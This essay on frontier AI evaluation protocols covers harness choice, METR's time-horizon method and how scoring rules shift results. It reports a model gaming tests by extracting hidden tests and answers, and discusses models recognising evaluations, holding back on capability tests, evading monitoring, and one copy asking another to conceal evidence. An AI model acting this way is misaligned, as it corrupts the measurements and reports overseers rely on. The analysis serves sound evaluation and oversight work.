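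OpenAI prefers the higher figure, but its argument is sound because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. A shared interface is not neutral if it removes something that only some companies' models rely on. ARC Prize has partly accepted this and now reports both results, each with a label.

The labels are useful only if people repeat them. TNW found that the widely quoted comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model, and admitted that it had printed the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

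The higher score is more relevant to Article 55. Under the Code, testers should match a model's expected use, and customers will use Astra with its memory intact. The lower score is useful for ranking models, which the law does not require. However, outsiders cannot see the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can repeat the run but cannot fully examine it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

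The scoring rule can change a result as much as the harness does. The best example is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure of task length, and people who forecast AI progress often rely on it.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task, six times under the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time and h is the model's horizon, the curve is

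P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the "50% time horizon". The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6, which means each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

Suppose a model attempts tasks of three lengths, with the same number of runs at each. The log-odds in the last column are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

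| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% | 1.2 |
| 2 hours | 65% | 0.6 |
| 8 hours | 35% | −0.6 |

The model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length and would reach zero at four hours, so its 50% horizon is four hours, although no task in the set takes that long. On the same curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 48 minutes.

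METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a four-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance of solving every four-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours.

Now suppose that the model passed another 15% of runs on the eight-hour tasks by cheating. The same behaviour then gives three different horizons, depending on how the evaluator scores those runs. If the evaluator counts them as failures, the horizon stays at four hours. If the evaluator excludes them, the success rate at eight hours becomes 35 out of 85, or 41%, and the horizon rises to almost five hours. If the evaluator counts them as successes, the rate rises to 50% and the horizon to about seven and a half hours.

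### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

This happened on a much larger scale when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

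| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

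METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The lowest follows METR's normal rule, which can understate a model's ability because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task honestly. The rate of cheating may also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a small change in the instructions could change the result.

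If METR's normal rule were part of a common protocol, every laboratory would report about 11.3 hours for Sol, and the agreement would look reassuring. But METR judged the risk using other evidence. From Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

For some risks, cheating is evidence of a dangerous skill. A model that extracts a hidden answer from the test environment has failed a programming test, but an evaluator worried about hacking should want to know about it, so no single rule for counting such attempts suits both purposes.

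### Too few long tasks

Even without cheating, METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models well. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

When a model solves some of the hardest tasks available, the evaluator can say that it is good but has little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein, also of METR, calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

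A confidence interval also omits the effect of choices the evaluator could reasonably have made differently. METR (2026) examined several such choices in March. About 15% of its tasks are public, and excluding them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, even though the high scores behind the difference seemed legitimate. Errors in the human times might also inflate the leading models' horizons. One method suggested a correction of about 30%, but METR could not rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

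Changing the task suite also changed the results. When METR switched to the January suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A protocol that specified "the METR time horizon" without naming the edition of the suite could therefore give substantially different results for the same model.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming, as METR does, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for inferring steady progress from the chart, but it matters less for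 comparing two current models, because outside that range the relationship is close to the one METR assumes.

METR has since updated the measure. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are also "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

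Longer tasks should help with the ceiling, but open-ended ones make scoring harder to standardise. Any laboratory can run a program that checks whether code passes its tests, but people differ on whether an evaluation design is useful. A second laboratory would therefore need to know how METR's staff judged the designs before it could reproduce the result.

### From the test suite to real work

Companies' internal records give a rough check on whether horizons predict real work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often its coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only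 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

On these figures, the agents' success rate in October was already below half for tasks of two to four hours. In February, METR had put the horizon of Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, at 12 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

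The gap is probably real but smaller than Naam's multiples suggest. His benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of model ability, because no measured horizon was available. The two sets of human times also aren't directly comparable, because METR's are for a newcomer to the task, such as a freelance contractor, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times faster.

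Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. For example, every METR task can be scored automatically, and none involves working with or competing against others. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That criticism goes too far if the aim is only to compare models on well-defined software tasks, but it is a fair warning to a provider that wants to use a time horizon to predict what its model will do in a workplace.

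### Equal settings or the best settings

Whether all models should get identical settings depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose model A scores 30% in a shared harness and 70% with the tools and memory its maker recommends, while model B scores 40% and 45%. A ranking based on the shared harness puts B first. An inspector who wants to know which model could do more damage should compare A's 70% with B's 45%, because an attacker can also follow the makers' recommendations.

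The Code's elicitation duty clearly favours the second approach, but its "similarly safe or safer" rule requires some of the first. A provider that compares a new model with an older one has to test both under the same conditions, or any difference in their scores may come from the harness. But equal conditions can also hide a real difference between models. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, so neither model seemed able to play. With OpenAI's settings, Sol played fairly well. If the games had tested a dangerous skill, a comparison in the official harness alone would have understated the risk from the newer model.

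METR's procedure is a workable compromise. METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then freezes the set-up and runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. Afterwards, staff check for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. The settings can differ between models, but METR searches for good settings in the same way for each one and does not tune them on the larger set. The institutes' international network recommends in its guidance much the same separation between development and test tasks.

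The amount of searching is harder to equalise than the steps. METR says a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators will spend less of that time on repairs, leaving more for searching, when the model is familiar and its developer supplies a set-up guide. Evaluators can at least record the hours they spent and what they tried.

Evaluators can also check whether they stopped too early by plotting the score against computing effort. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 59.3% to 62.7% over the three highest settings. A score still rising at the highest setting is best read as a minimum. The adapter scores are flat, but partly because they were already almost 100%. A flat curve is stronger evidence that more computing effort wouldn't help when it levels off well below 100%.

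Checks of this kind don't cover techniques that nobody tried. Before July, testers could have run GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness at every effort level without learning what it could do when it kept its reasoning. People who know the model still need to do open-ended work, and a protocol can set aside time for it without specifying what they should find.

### When the model recognises the test

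All these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, but models can increasingly distinguish between the two. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR did not report how often this happened or how much it changed the model's behaviour. Apollo Research had already raised the same concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

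A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters most for tests of what it tends to do. If a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real cases, but recognises four out of five tests and always follows its instructions in those, testers would see violations in only 2% of runs. With 1,000 runs, they would report a 95% interval of about 1% to 3%, which excludes the true rate. A second laboratory using the same protocol would get a similar result, and more runs would only narrow the interval around 2%.

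In tests of ability, a model might hold back, which would make a dangerous skill look absent. It might also try to raise its score by working out how the scorer operates, as Sol did when it looked for hidden tests. Either behaviour weakens external validity, because the score partly reflects the model's response to being tested.

A standard protocol could make tests easier for models to recognise. If every laboratory uses the same instructions and simulated servers, and the documents describing them are public, those documents may end up in later models' training data. Evaluators can vary the surface details and keep some tasks private, though each variation makes the results slightly less comparable.

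Reading the model's reasoning is the most direct check, but it works only as long as the reasoning is honest. METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's faults, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught them and because OpenAI avoids training on the reasoning in ways that would teach the model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. In one reported incident, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

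METR concludes that no traditional test before release can settle the matter, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A provider can compare test results with records of how the model behaves when used inside the company, as OpenAI did when it shared incidents with METR. A protocol can require this evidence but cannot specify in advance how much is enough.

### What to fix and what to justify

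A standards committee or the AI Office could settle much of this now without naming a benchmark. The rules in the left column of the table mostly concern recording and arithmetic, so they would still apply if the tasks changed. The choices in the right column depend on the model and the harm in question.

| Part of the protocol | What a common text can fix now | What the provider must justify |
|---|---|---|
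| Harness | One run in a shared harness and one in the provider's recommended set-up, with exact versions | Whether the tools match those of likely users and attackers |
| Elicitation | Separate tasks for tuning and scoring, and a log of what testers tried | Whether the search went far enough |
| Computing budget | Scores at several budgets | How large the highest budget should be |
| Runs and uncertainty | A minimum number of runs and a method for the interval | Whether the suite has enough hard tasks |
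| Cheating | A definition, a review of transcripts, and the score under each counting rule | Which counting rule suits the risk |
| Test recognition | A search of the model's reasoning for signs of it | How far behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use |

The extra cost of a second run is modest for a frontier developer. Astra's best runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $45,000 for both harnesses together. That would be expensive for a small outside evaluator, which is an argument for having the provider pay for the computing time.

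Reporting several scores also makes a decision harder when they fall on different sides of a danger threshold. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below that threshold under METR's normal rule and above it under the other two. A protocol that fixed the normal rule in advance would give the company a clear answer, but METR's reviewers would not believe it. The company would do better to apply the safeguards for now, repair the tasks that the model had exploited, and rerun them.
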